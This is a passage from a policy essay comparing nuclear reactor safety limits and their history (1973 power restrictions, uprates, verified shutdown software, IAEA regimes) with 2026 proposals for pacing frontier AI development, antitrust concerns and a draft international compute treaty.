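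*Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.46) sets five criteria for the calculated accident.

| What the calculation must show | Limit | Physical reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) | Hotter zirconium reacts rapidly with steam and becomes brittle |
| Cladding turned to oxide | 17% of its thickness at any point | Heavily oxidised tubes can shatter when cold water returns |
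| Hydrogen produced | 1% of what the cladding around the fuel could produce | Hydrogen can burn or explode |
| Shape of the core | Still coolable | Water must be able to reach the fuel |
| Long-term temperature | Acceptably low | Decay heat continues long after the accident |

The reaction behind the first three rows is

Zr + 2H₂O → ZrO₂ + 2H₂ + heat.

Oxidation speeds up as the metal gets hotter, so the heat it releases can speed it up further. According to *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (2026), regulators chose the temperature and oxidation limits as stand-ins for the requirement in the fourth row, that the core keep a shape water can cool.

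A computer model calculates this temperature, since nobody measures it in a working reactor. The operator has to keep power low enough for the calculated temperature to stay under 2,200 °F. The regulations therefore treat mistakes in the model as a safety matter. An operator who finds an error that changes the calculated temperature by more than 50 °F has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other remedy.

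### The power cuts of 1973

In June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued interim criteria for emergency cooling, with a temperature limit of 2,300 °F. Critics doubted that the cooling would work as the models predicted, and the AEC held hearings on whether to make the criteria permanent. By the end of 1972 the safety part of the hearings had produced over 22,000 pages of transcript, according to *Nader v. Ray* (US District Court for the District of Columbia, 1973).

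During those hearings, engineers discovered that fuel pellets at Ginna, a reactor in New York State, had shrunk in use. This shrinkage, called densification, can leave gaps in the stack of pellets, where the cladding may collapse and the power can rise locally. It also widens the space between the pellets and the cladding, which makes it harder for heat to escape the pellets. They then run hotter and have more heat to release if the reactor loses its cooling water.

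Morris Rosen, a technical assistant in the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing directorate, called the accepted fuel model "rather naive" in the 1972 memo *General Comments on the Ginna Fuel Problem*. He complained that people had until recently ignored signs of the problem in many reactors. The memo proposed restricting power at every reactor whose fuel had seen moderately heavy use until people fully understood how the fuel behaved. It also suggested discussing a general moratorium on power increases, which might have meant only freezing reactors at their existing ratings.

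General Electric (GE), which made the boiling water reactors, at first told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) that densification would have a negligible effect on its fuel. The AEC's staff made GE develop a model anyway and prescribed some of the model's assumptions. A table filed with the AEC's *Further Operating Limits for Ten Boiling Water Reactors* (1973) gives GE's results for one type of fuel at Oyster Creek in New Jersey. At full power, the calculated temperature was 2,237 °F under the interim assumptions. It rose above 2,300 °F under pessimistic assumptions, to about 2,415 °F when they applied only to the most critical fuel rod and to more than 2,700 °F when they applied to every rod.

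On Friday, 24 August 1973, the AEC ordered ten boiling water reactors to limit their heat output per foot of fuel. They were Oyster Creek, Nine Mile Point, Vermont Yankee, Millstone, Pilgrim, Monticello, two reactors at Dresden and two at Quad Cities. Giambusso (1973), in *Fuel Densification*, gave Monticello's owner until noon on Monday to explain how it had complied and how much power the plant could still produce. At any height in the core, the rods in each fuel assembly could average no more than 11.5 kilowatts per foot. A separate limit for individual rods was

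17.5 × (1 − 0.038 × L/12) kilowatts per foot,

where L is the height in feet above the bottom of the 12-foot core. This limit falls from 17.5 at the bottom to 16.8 at the top, because the analysis assumed that the gaps between pellets would be larger higher up.

Oyster Creek's owner replied on the Monday that the plant was running at 1,754 megawatts of heat, or 90.8% of its rated power. The reply, in a file from the Atomic Energy Commission (1973), also showed how much depended on spreading the power evenly through the core. For the most restricted type of fuel, the allowed power in megawatts was roughly

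3,515 / F,

where F, the peaking factor, measures how far power in the hottest part of the core exceeds the average. With F at 1.82, the plant could run at its full 1,930 megawatts. With F at 2.33, it could run at only 1,510, or 78%. The operator could therefore recover some output by rearranging where the core produced its heat.

The ten orders didn't set a common percentage cut or an end date. The AEC expected reductions at "some or all" of the reactors, so Oyster Creek's 9.2% cut can't be assumed to apply to the others. Some restrictions may have been brief, since by mid-December Vermont Yankee's owner had applied for higher limits based on a revised GE model. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had just taken over the AEC's regulatory work, imposed a much deeper cut, limiting the Duane Arnold and Cooper reactors to half power. The NRC issued its *Order for Modification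 of License* because of possible damage to the channels around the fuel.

Utilities fought hardest against the more drastic remedy of shutting reactors down. In May 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Friends of the Earth sued to shut down 20 reactors over doubts about emergency cooling. Nineteen utilities joined the case to oppose them. GE also intervened, arguing partly that overturning the interim criteria could weaken it against other reactor makers and suppliers of fossil-fuel plants. In July the US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that a shutdown could increase oil use and cause power shortages in several regions, including those around Chicago and New York. It dismissed the case largely because the plaintiffs had not first taken their complaint through the AEC's procedures.

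The D.C. Circuit was also reluctant to impose cuts. In *Friends of the Earth v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1973), decided the same day the AEC issued its orders, two judges declined to overturn an AEC decision that let nine plants stay at their authorised power while research on densification continued. In *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975), the court upheld the AEC's refusal to shut down or restrict the 20 reactors. The law required "reasonable assurance" of safety, not certainty. The court added that if any adverse testimony forced a shutdown, the regulator could never investigate stricter standards without putting every existing plant in doubt. Any rule that penalises uncertainty has this problem, because it gives people a reason not to look for more.

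### How utilities won back output

Pressure to restore power came quickly. Minutes from the Atomic Energy Commission show that in October 1973, the month Arab oil producers began their embargo, the commissioners wanted a list of plants running below full power and ways to return them to it. They also wanted staff to examine the agency's conservative approach.

The permanent rule of January 1974 was nevertheless stricter. It lowered the temperature limit to 2,200 °F, and its Appendix K specified pessimistic assumptions that engineers had to use. For example, they had to assume 20% more decay heat than the standard estimate. These assumptions allowed for what engineers didn't know, but combining many of them could produce a calculated temperature far higher than in any likely accident. Operators who learned more about how their reactors behaved gained little from it when they had to leave that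 knowledge out of their models.

In September 1988 the NRC gave operators a choice. They could keep using Appendix K or switch to a realistic model, provided that they compared it with experiments, estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of meeting the criteria. In simplified form, the new test for temperature was

T(P) + U ≤ 2,200 °F,

where T(P) is the best estimate of the peak temperature at power P, and U is the allowance for uncertainty. Suppose that T is 1,800 °F at full power, that U is 400 °F, and that each extra 1% of power adds 15 °F. The plant has no room to increase its power. If research cuts U to 250 °F, it can run 10% harder with the same degree of confidence. (These numbers are invented.)

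Engineers often estimate the combined effect by running the model 59 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. The chance that all 59 results fall within the lowest 95% of possible outcomes is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, so engineers can be just over 95% confident that the highest of the 59 temperatures exceeds 95% of the possible outcomes. If that temperature is below 2,200 °F, the plant passes, assuming that the model and the ranges are right.

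Regulators have approved 172 power increases, or uprates, since 1977. The NRC's *Approved Applications for Power Uprates* gives a total of 24,089 megawatts of heat, or about 8,030 megawatts of electricity, roughly the output of eight large reactors. The list includes seven of the ten reactors restricted in August 1973, with increases from 1.5% at Pilgrim to 20% at Vermont Yankee. Regulators approved Vermont Yankee's increase in 2006, more than thirty years after the order.

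Better models account for only part of that total. The NRC says an uprate usually requires fresher or more highly enriched fuel, and the pumps, pipes and generators must be able to handle the extra steam. Uprates also began before the 1988 rule, with the first approvals in 1977. The effect of knowledge is clearest in the 73 uprates that operators obtained just by measuring reactor power more accurately. Together they account for about a seventh of the added heat output.

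Until 2000, most operators had to analyse emergency cooling as if the reactor were running at 102% of its licensed power, in case their instruments read too low. The NRC (2000) then let them replace the 2% margin with the actual error of their instruments. An operator with a meter accurate to 0.4% could raise its licensed power by about 1.6% without changing the power assumed in the accident analysis. Fort Calhoun in Nebraska received approval for a 1.6% increase in January 2004, but its meter turned out to be less accurate than expected. The owner asked to return to the old limit before using the new one, and the NRC agreed within a week.

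### Making ignorance expensive

A limit of this kind makes uncertainty expensive for the company best placed to reduce it. Under the 1988 rule, a utility that understood its fuel better could sell more electricity, whereas under an outright ban it would gain nothing. A regulator could treat opaque AI designs similarly, restricting what they may do and relaxing each restriction as developers show that they understand the relevant behaviour. Interpretability research would then pay for itself, so companies would have a reason to fund it even if their rivals did not. How states could write conditions for relaxing restrictions into an agreement is a separate problem.

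Regulators have also applied the idea to reactor size. In the early 1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission saw reactors growing faster than its experience of running them. Its guide advised limiting new plants to existing sizes, with a ceiling of 3,800 megawatts of heat, until enough experience had accumulated. A cap on training compute that rises as understanding of current models improves would work in much the same way.

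A utility, however, profits from proving that a margin is too large, but not from discovering that it is too small. Somebody without a stake in higher output therefore has to fund research into whether margins are too small. In 1973 the AEC's staff did their own calculations and, prudently given GE's first answer, had Brookhaven National Laboratory check some of the company's. Research did eventually find new ways in which cladding can become brittle, and the NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* proposed to revise the rule accordingly, but the rule in force in July 2026 still had the limits of 2,200 °F and 17%.

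Rosen raised a deeper objection in the 1972 memo. The AEC had let Ginna restart with a lower temperature limit of 1,800 °F for its damaged fuel, and had calculated how much power that allowed. But nobody knew whether damaged fuel would behave acceptably below some temperature, as the calculation assumed. Lowering a limit helps only when people know roughly how the danger depends on it, and with AI they may not. Engineers can estimate T and U for a reactor core because they know the physics and can heat real fuel rods in a laboratory. Nobody has a comparable formula linking an AI system's compute or permissions to its chance of causing a disaster, so a regulator would have to set the first limits largely by judgement.

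### Shutdown systems simple enough to check

Reactor designers also make a sacrifice closer to the one an interpretable AI design requires. The system that runs a plant from day to day can be complicated because a separate protection system monitors a few measurements and shuts the reactor down if they cross fixed thresholds. Designers keep the protection system simple so that engineers can analyse it thoroughly. This gives up flexibility and sometimes output, since a crude threshold may stop a reactor that a more sophisticated program would have kept running safely.

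In the 1980s, the designers of Darlington, a four-reactor nuclear station in Ontario, put the decision logic of both emergency shutdown systems into software. One system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and the other injects an absorbing liquid. Each system has three channels and acts only when two of them agree. The programs were tiny by modern standards, but Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board could not tell from testing alone that they were safe.

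On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, the board had three teams check the software. The first wrote tables of what the software was required to do in every case, the second used the code to write tables of what each part of the program did, and the third compared the two sets. The work delayed the station's licensing. The board eventually accepted the software but concluded that the code would be too hard to maintain, and the utility spent much of the 1990s redesigning it.

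The board therefore required a real sacrifice for readability, even though the programs already appeared to work. But it required this only for a task that engineers could describe in tables, and it left the rest of the plant's software alone. A small, readable program could hold an opaque AI model to a limit on spending or network connections, much as the conventional program vets a neural network's landing path. It couldn't detect subtly dishonest research, because nobody can describe in a table how to identify it.

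### Peer review for safety, inspectors for materials

An American regulator imposed all of these limits on American companies, and no foreign inspector checks that a reactor's calculated temperature stays below 2,200 °F. Two international arrangements do cover civil reactors, and they are easy to confuse because both involve the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since 1996, deals with accidents. Each member state regulates its own plants, writes a report on them every three years and answers questions from the other members at a review meeting. The debates are confidential. The convention has no inspectors or penalties and relies on the members' wish to look competent to their peers.

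Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards, which let inspectors verify that nuclear material has not been diverted to make weapons. The inspectors compare records with the material itself, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. They work with definite quantities, such as the 8 kilograms of plutonium that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Safeguards inspections do not assess reactor safety, so a plant with broken emergency pumps could pass one.

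States accepted intrusive checks where a rival's cheating could threaten them and where inspectors had something to count. For safety, they accepted peer review but have resisted anything stronger. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require states to design new plants to prevent lasting contamination and upgrade old plants towards the same goal. The United States and others opposed the amendment. At a conference in February 2015, the members adopted its aims in a declaration without legal force.

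An agreement on AI designs would need to cover safety, as the convention does, with inspections like those of the safeguards system. Nuclear policy has no example of this combination.

### Whether rivals stood to gain

The reactor limits may have been easy to accept because rivals could not exploit them. When Oyster Creek ran at 91% of its power, its customers may have paid for more oil, but the Soviet Union gained no advantage over the United States. An accident would also have harmed the country that ran the reactor more than any other. In the invented game between two AI developers, this corresponds to a prize that is split almost evenly whatever either developer does, with much of the harm falling on the one that takes the risk. Under those conditions, restraint is the better choice even without an agreement, which would also explain why a weak convention has been enough for most governments.

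Nuclear power always involved some national rivalry. According to a short history by the NRC, officials pushed for civil reactors in 1954 more because they feared falling behind other nations than because of any need for electricity. The AEC still restricted reactors two decades later, but not all governments accepted similar limits. The Soviet Union built reactors like those at Chernobyl without the full containment buildings that were standard in the West, so governments may not choose caution even when it would put them at only a small competitive disadvantage.

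The B Reactor at Hanford in Washington State, a military reactor that made plutonium for weapons, is a useful comparison with civil plants. It started in 1944 with a design power of 250 megawatts, and by the 1960s its operators were running it at more than 2,000. Some of that increase reflected better knowledge, as it did in civil plants. But, as with military aircraft, no independent regulator licensed the reactor. It was also an early design built in wartime, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference from civil plants came from the arms race.

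The US government now treats electricity supply as a strategic matter, which is a further test of the safety limits. An executive order of May 2025 pressed the NRC to weigh economic and national-security benefits alongside safety, according to POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). In September 2026 the agency proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor regulations (Goldberg, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, 2026). National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes new hearing rules that put the smaller types of uprate on the fastest track. The NRC's *Expected Applications for Power Uprates* lists 32 applications due by 2032, totaling about 2,400 megawatts of electricity.

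Faster reviews can be just as careful, and the temperature criterion survived the first year of these changes. But pressure on the regulator grew once the government came to see more output as a national advantage. Governments already see advanced AI that way, so a limit on it would face similar pressure from the start.

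## AI companies' attempts to agree on restraint in 2026

In 2026, no American agency had clear power to slow a leading AI developer the way regulators slowed ten reactors in 1973. The developers tried to agree on limits themselves. By December, their efforts had produced several public promises and one measurable delay, but no limit on how anyone designs a model.

### A unilateral promise withdrawn

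In early 2026, Anthropic retreated from a promise to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It had made that promise in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. By May 2025 it had already dropped a smaller promise, to fully define the fourth of its safety levels before releasing a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released such a model without doing so. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

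Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, removed Anthropic's central promise to stop unilaterally. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves the more demanding safeguards into the second group. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace. It still promises to delay development if the risks are serious and it has a significant lead. The strongest team in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly when every team's capability is public, taking only as much care as its lead allows.

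Other companies' promises were no firmer. At the 2024 Seoul summit, 16 companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But each company wrote its own safety framework and could change the limits in it.

### From the July statement to Amodei's plan

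In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that applied much the same reasoning to the whole industry. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

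The statement was not binding, did not require anyone to give up any capability, and contained no commitments that could be verified. The signatories also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in a panic. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the laboratories to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

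Pachocki went a little further on 6 September in *An Alien Mind*. According to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), he called for voluntary slowdowns until the laboratories had common safety standards, which he left to be defined later.

Amodei published a fuller plan on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with rival states.

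Only the proposal for evaluators came with a commitment. Anthropic adopted it at once, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and roughly the permissions of an internal risk team. They would check, among other things, whether a company trains its models the way it claims to, which an agreement on designs would also require. The blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by the end of November the access fell short of what was promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. A model's architecture is among the secrets they guard most closely.

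The replies on slowing down were supportive but vague. Elon Musk of xAI (now also called SpaceXAI) wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Nobody named a permissible rate of progress, so it is impossible to tell how much capability they were offering to give up.

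### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have both an internal team and an independent outside evaluator check that the monitoring works, and have a board committee oversee the monitoring and the checks.

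Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, so each company can choose its own. Signatories also give up no obvious capability. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes a 308-word document with no deadlines or penalties that asks for controls every signatory already had. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

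The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that because the companies' promises are public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could punish a company that broke them. The threat of punishment would discourage secret breaches but do little to stop a company from openly withdrawing a promise, as Anthropic did in February.

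In November, a different group backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, supported independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong. Google and Meta had not signed, and nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced.

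### A common ceiling and a waiting period

Pachocki returned on 22 November with something closer to a rule. As The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) explains, he wants developers to compare models by perplexity and agree on limits that none of them will cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss:

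perplexity = e^loss.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7, and GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, or a perplexity of 2.5. Pachocki associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. He did not set a first limit or a date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

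A ceiling on loss would greatly reduce the disadvantage of choosing an interpretable design, without requiring anyone to use one. A developer with an opaque model would have to stop at the ceiling, while a developer with an interpretable model could keep improving it until it reached the ceiling too. At the central growth rate of effective compute, that would take about two extra months with a G of 2 and about 14 with a G of 100. After that, the interpretable model's main disadvantage would be its running cost. The ceiling would also reward research into understanding AI, much as the 1988 reactor rule rewarded better models of the fuel.

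The weak point, which Pachocki acknowledges, is that models can become more capable without a lower loss, for example by reasoning for longer. A developer at the ceiling would presumably use its spare compute this way, so the two designs wouldn't stay equally capable for long. Developers also use different test data, which makes their losses hard to compare.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His five principles are risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and control over the pace of the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that developers could not use a much more capable model to help build the next generation for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. It also reports that regulators could block models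 that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds. The proposals are not binding unless a legislature enacts them.

Anthropic also acted alone, postponing the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), it is also testing a 14-day wait before its most advanced new models can help improve their successors. These are the year's only promises of restraint with a definite size, so they can be compared with a capability gap. The table shows the gap (G) that would put a developer as far behind as each delay would, at the same two growth rates of effective compute (g) as before.

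| Delay | Equivalent G if g = 10 | Equivalent G if g = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's trial) | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's postponement) | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 60 days (proposed law) | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 90 days (proposed law) | 1.8 | 2.6 |

So a leading company has voluntarily accepted a delay about as long as a design with a G of 1.3 to 1.6 would cause. Those values are at the low end of the range that fits the evidence on Steerling-8B. The table overstates the sacrifice because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research during the postponement, and the waiting periods restrict only one use of a finished model. Diario TI reports that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

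WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites a METR estimate that, before the delay, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a company could pause for six weeks in every twelve and still match its old pace. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% the day it announced the delay. Investors may have been reacting to something else, but they evidently didn't see six weeks as ruinous.

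### Why nobody proposed a limit on design

A company could keep all of these promises with a completely opaque model, and the architecture of OpenAI's Astra would not have broken any of them. The closest thing to a design rule is Anthropic's internal practice of assessing the safety and monitorability of important algorithmic advances before using them in training, which Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic decides for itself how to act on the results. Under Amodei's proposed law, a regulator might refuse a model partly because nobody could understand its internal workings, but the law wouldn't require developers to build a different kind. In his September plan, interpretability research is only one possible use of the time companies gained.

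The size of the sacrifice doesn't fully explain this. Amodei hoped that slowing down would add a year or two before models reached critical capability levels. Using weight-sparse transformers would set a developer back by about the same amount, 14 to 21 months on the central estimate.

If every company slows down equally, the leader stays in the lead. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) quotes Amodei's comparison with Cold War limits on missiles, which reduced the possible destruction but left each country its deterrent. A rule about designs, however, would probably change the ranking, because some companies' methods would fit it better than others'. A slowdown is also temporary, while a design that needs more compute per answer costs more for as long as people use it.

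A delay is also easier to verify than interpretability, which has no agreed measure. An evaluator with site access can confirm, without learning anything about the model's architecture, that a training run hasn't started. Finally, a delay doesn't commit anyone to a theory of what makes AI safe. A researcher who thinks readable circuits are the key to safety and one who thinks they are a dead end can both make good use of six weeks, but they are unlikely to sign the same design rule.

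### The antitrust problem

Even if the companies could settle on a rule, agreeing to it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to sell a slower or weaker product, but an agreement among competitors to do so could violate the Act. A joint promise to use interpretable designs would be easy to portray as a deal to charge customers higher prices for worse products.

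Good intentions may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that anyone who thinks competition itself is harmful in some industry should take the argument to Congress. Courts have some reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the large American carmakers settled federal charges that they had conspired not to compete in developing pollution controls. If the charges were right, the carmakers had held back technology the public needed.

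The first lawsuit over an AI slowdown came six days after Amodei's September essay. Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say a coordinated slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They cite as evidence the July statement, which refers to competitive pressure, and the replies to Amodei's essay.

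The plaintiffs argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", in the words of the complaint quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is very close to the Supreme Court's position in 1978. The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the companies asking the government for rules either.

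The harder part of their case is probably showing that there was an agreement at all, since a few supportive posts, one of them three words long, don't set a limit on anything. An agreement precise enough to verify would be much easier to challenge, which is a problem for anyone who wants coordination to work.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the Accord might serve as the waiver, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, and the president signed it too. If so, the clause containing that agreement could be the most important part of the document.

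The Accord may well make federal officials more reluctant to sue over such meetings, but it otherwise offers weak protection. A president can't amend the Sherman Act by signing an accord, and private citizens brought the existing lawsuit. The clause also covers safety standards and best practices, which don't obviously include limits on capability. The enforcers are not clearly sympathetic either. AI Central reports that the FTC's chairman has described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy for shutting out competitors. The government has provided firmer protection before. During the pandemic in 2020, it used the Defense Production Act to give medical suppliers an antitrust defence while they coordinated under its supervision. A law requiring certain designs would be firmer still, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

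### A few leaders, or a cartel of incumbents

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks people exaggerate how hard coordination is. In a 2022 essay, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she criticised the assumption that coordination needs something like a world government, with every party resisting a constant temptation to defect. If a race is bad for the racers themselves, they may only need to realise this and see that others do too, which makes the situation essentially an assurance game. She also pointed out that societies have often held back from technologies that looked valuable.

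Grace's argument is stronger when only a few developers matter. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominated the frontier in September 2026. Two companies can watch each other far more easily than twenty can. OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, which supports Grace's argument, although the promise covered only the least demanding part of the plan.

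How much capability the leading companies can give up depends on how far ahead they are. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. At the central growth rate, a three-month lead corresponds to a G of about 2.7, so two leaders that agreed to a larger gap would soon fall behind a third company. If every American company joined, the limit would be their lead over China, which corresponds to a G of 7 to 50, and even 50 is too low for today's weight-sparse transformers.

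Critics see the same small group as a potential cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company winning the race decide how to police it. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the Accord's four layers into law, six companies would have written rules they already met, while smaller rivals would have to build the same apparatus from nothing. Smaller laboratories had a similar complaint in August, when Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported critics' fears that an unpublished federal framework would give some companies a head start.

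The charge is fairly convincing against committees and audits, which cost a small company proportionally more. It is less convincing against limits on capability, which restrict the leading company first and give the others time to catch up. Amodei's law would also exempt smaller companies. A design rule could favor either small or large companies, depending on the gap G. If the gap were small, a specialist like Guide Labs, which already sells a partly interpretable model, might gain on the largest companies. If it were a hundredfold, only the companies with the most chips could comply.

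### How governments could shift the cost

Governments can also make it financially worthwhile for a single company to choose an interpretable design, for example through liability. This avoids the antitrust problem because rivals don't have to agree on anything. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they have complied with AI safety law. If courts came to regard an opaque design as careless wherever an interpretable one would have sufficed, its developer would be liable for more of the harm it caused. Like Tan's proposed penalty, this works only for accidents that leave survivors who are able to sue.

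Another is the purchasing preference that the Federation of American Scientists memo recommends. American agencies already do something similar for domestic goods. Under the Buy American rules, a civilian agency generally adds 20 or 30% to a foreign bid before comparing it with a domestic one, and it could treat opaque AI systems the same way. Suppose that compute accounts for half the price of an AI service, and that an interpretable system needs m times as much compute per answer. Its price is then

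0.5 + 0.5m

times that of the opaque system. A 20% preference makes up the difference as long as m is no more than 1.4. Steerling-8B's concept module adds only about 3.5% to the compute per token, so it would qualify easily on price. At an m of 100 the service would cost about 50 times as much, and no plausible preference would help.

A price preference doesn't make up for worse answers, so it suits tasks where an interpretable system can meet a fixed standard, such as scoring applications from structured records. The agency would also have to specify the grade of interpretability it was paying for, or suppliers would offer the cheapest grade.

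## A treaty on AI designs: what would have to be verified

Liability rules and purchasing preferences can push companies towards interpretable designs, but only in the countries that adopt them. To bind developers in rival countries, governments would need a treaty, and each would want evidence that the others were complying. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, contains the full text of a proposed AI treaty, with the United States and China as its leading members. The treaty is meant to stop anyone building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, before they know how to do it safely. It would halt all large-scale training and has no rule about interpretable designs, but it shows how much verification such a rule would need.

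### The draft agreement

The draft sorts training runs by the compute they use.

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much compute as the upper limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict how large a training run has to be to produce a dangerous model.

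Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common NVIDIA chip, and move it to a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. A cluster of that size is also too slow for serious cheating under the draft. Even if it ran efficiently, it would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

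Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider this feasible because so few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would let ever smaller clusters train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 a year. MIRI separately estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for later developers, which would make the treaty much harder to maintain. A technical body would decide which research to ban and which to allow under supervision.

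If one country suspects another of hiding a site, it can request a challenge inspection. The accused country must then give access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, an executive council must approve each inspection unanimously, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. As written, either country could block an inspection on its own territory.

### Permitting interpretable designs

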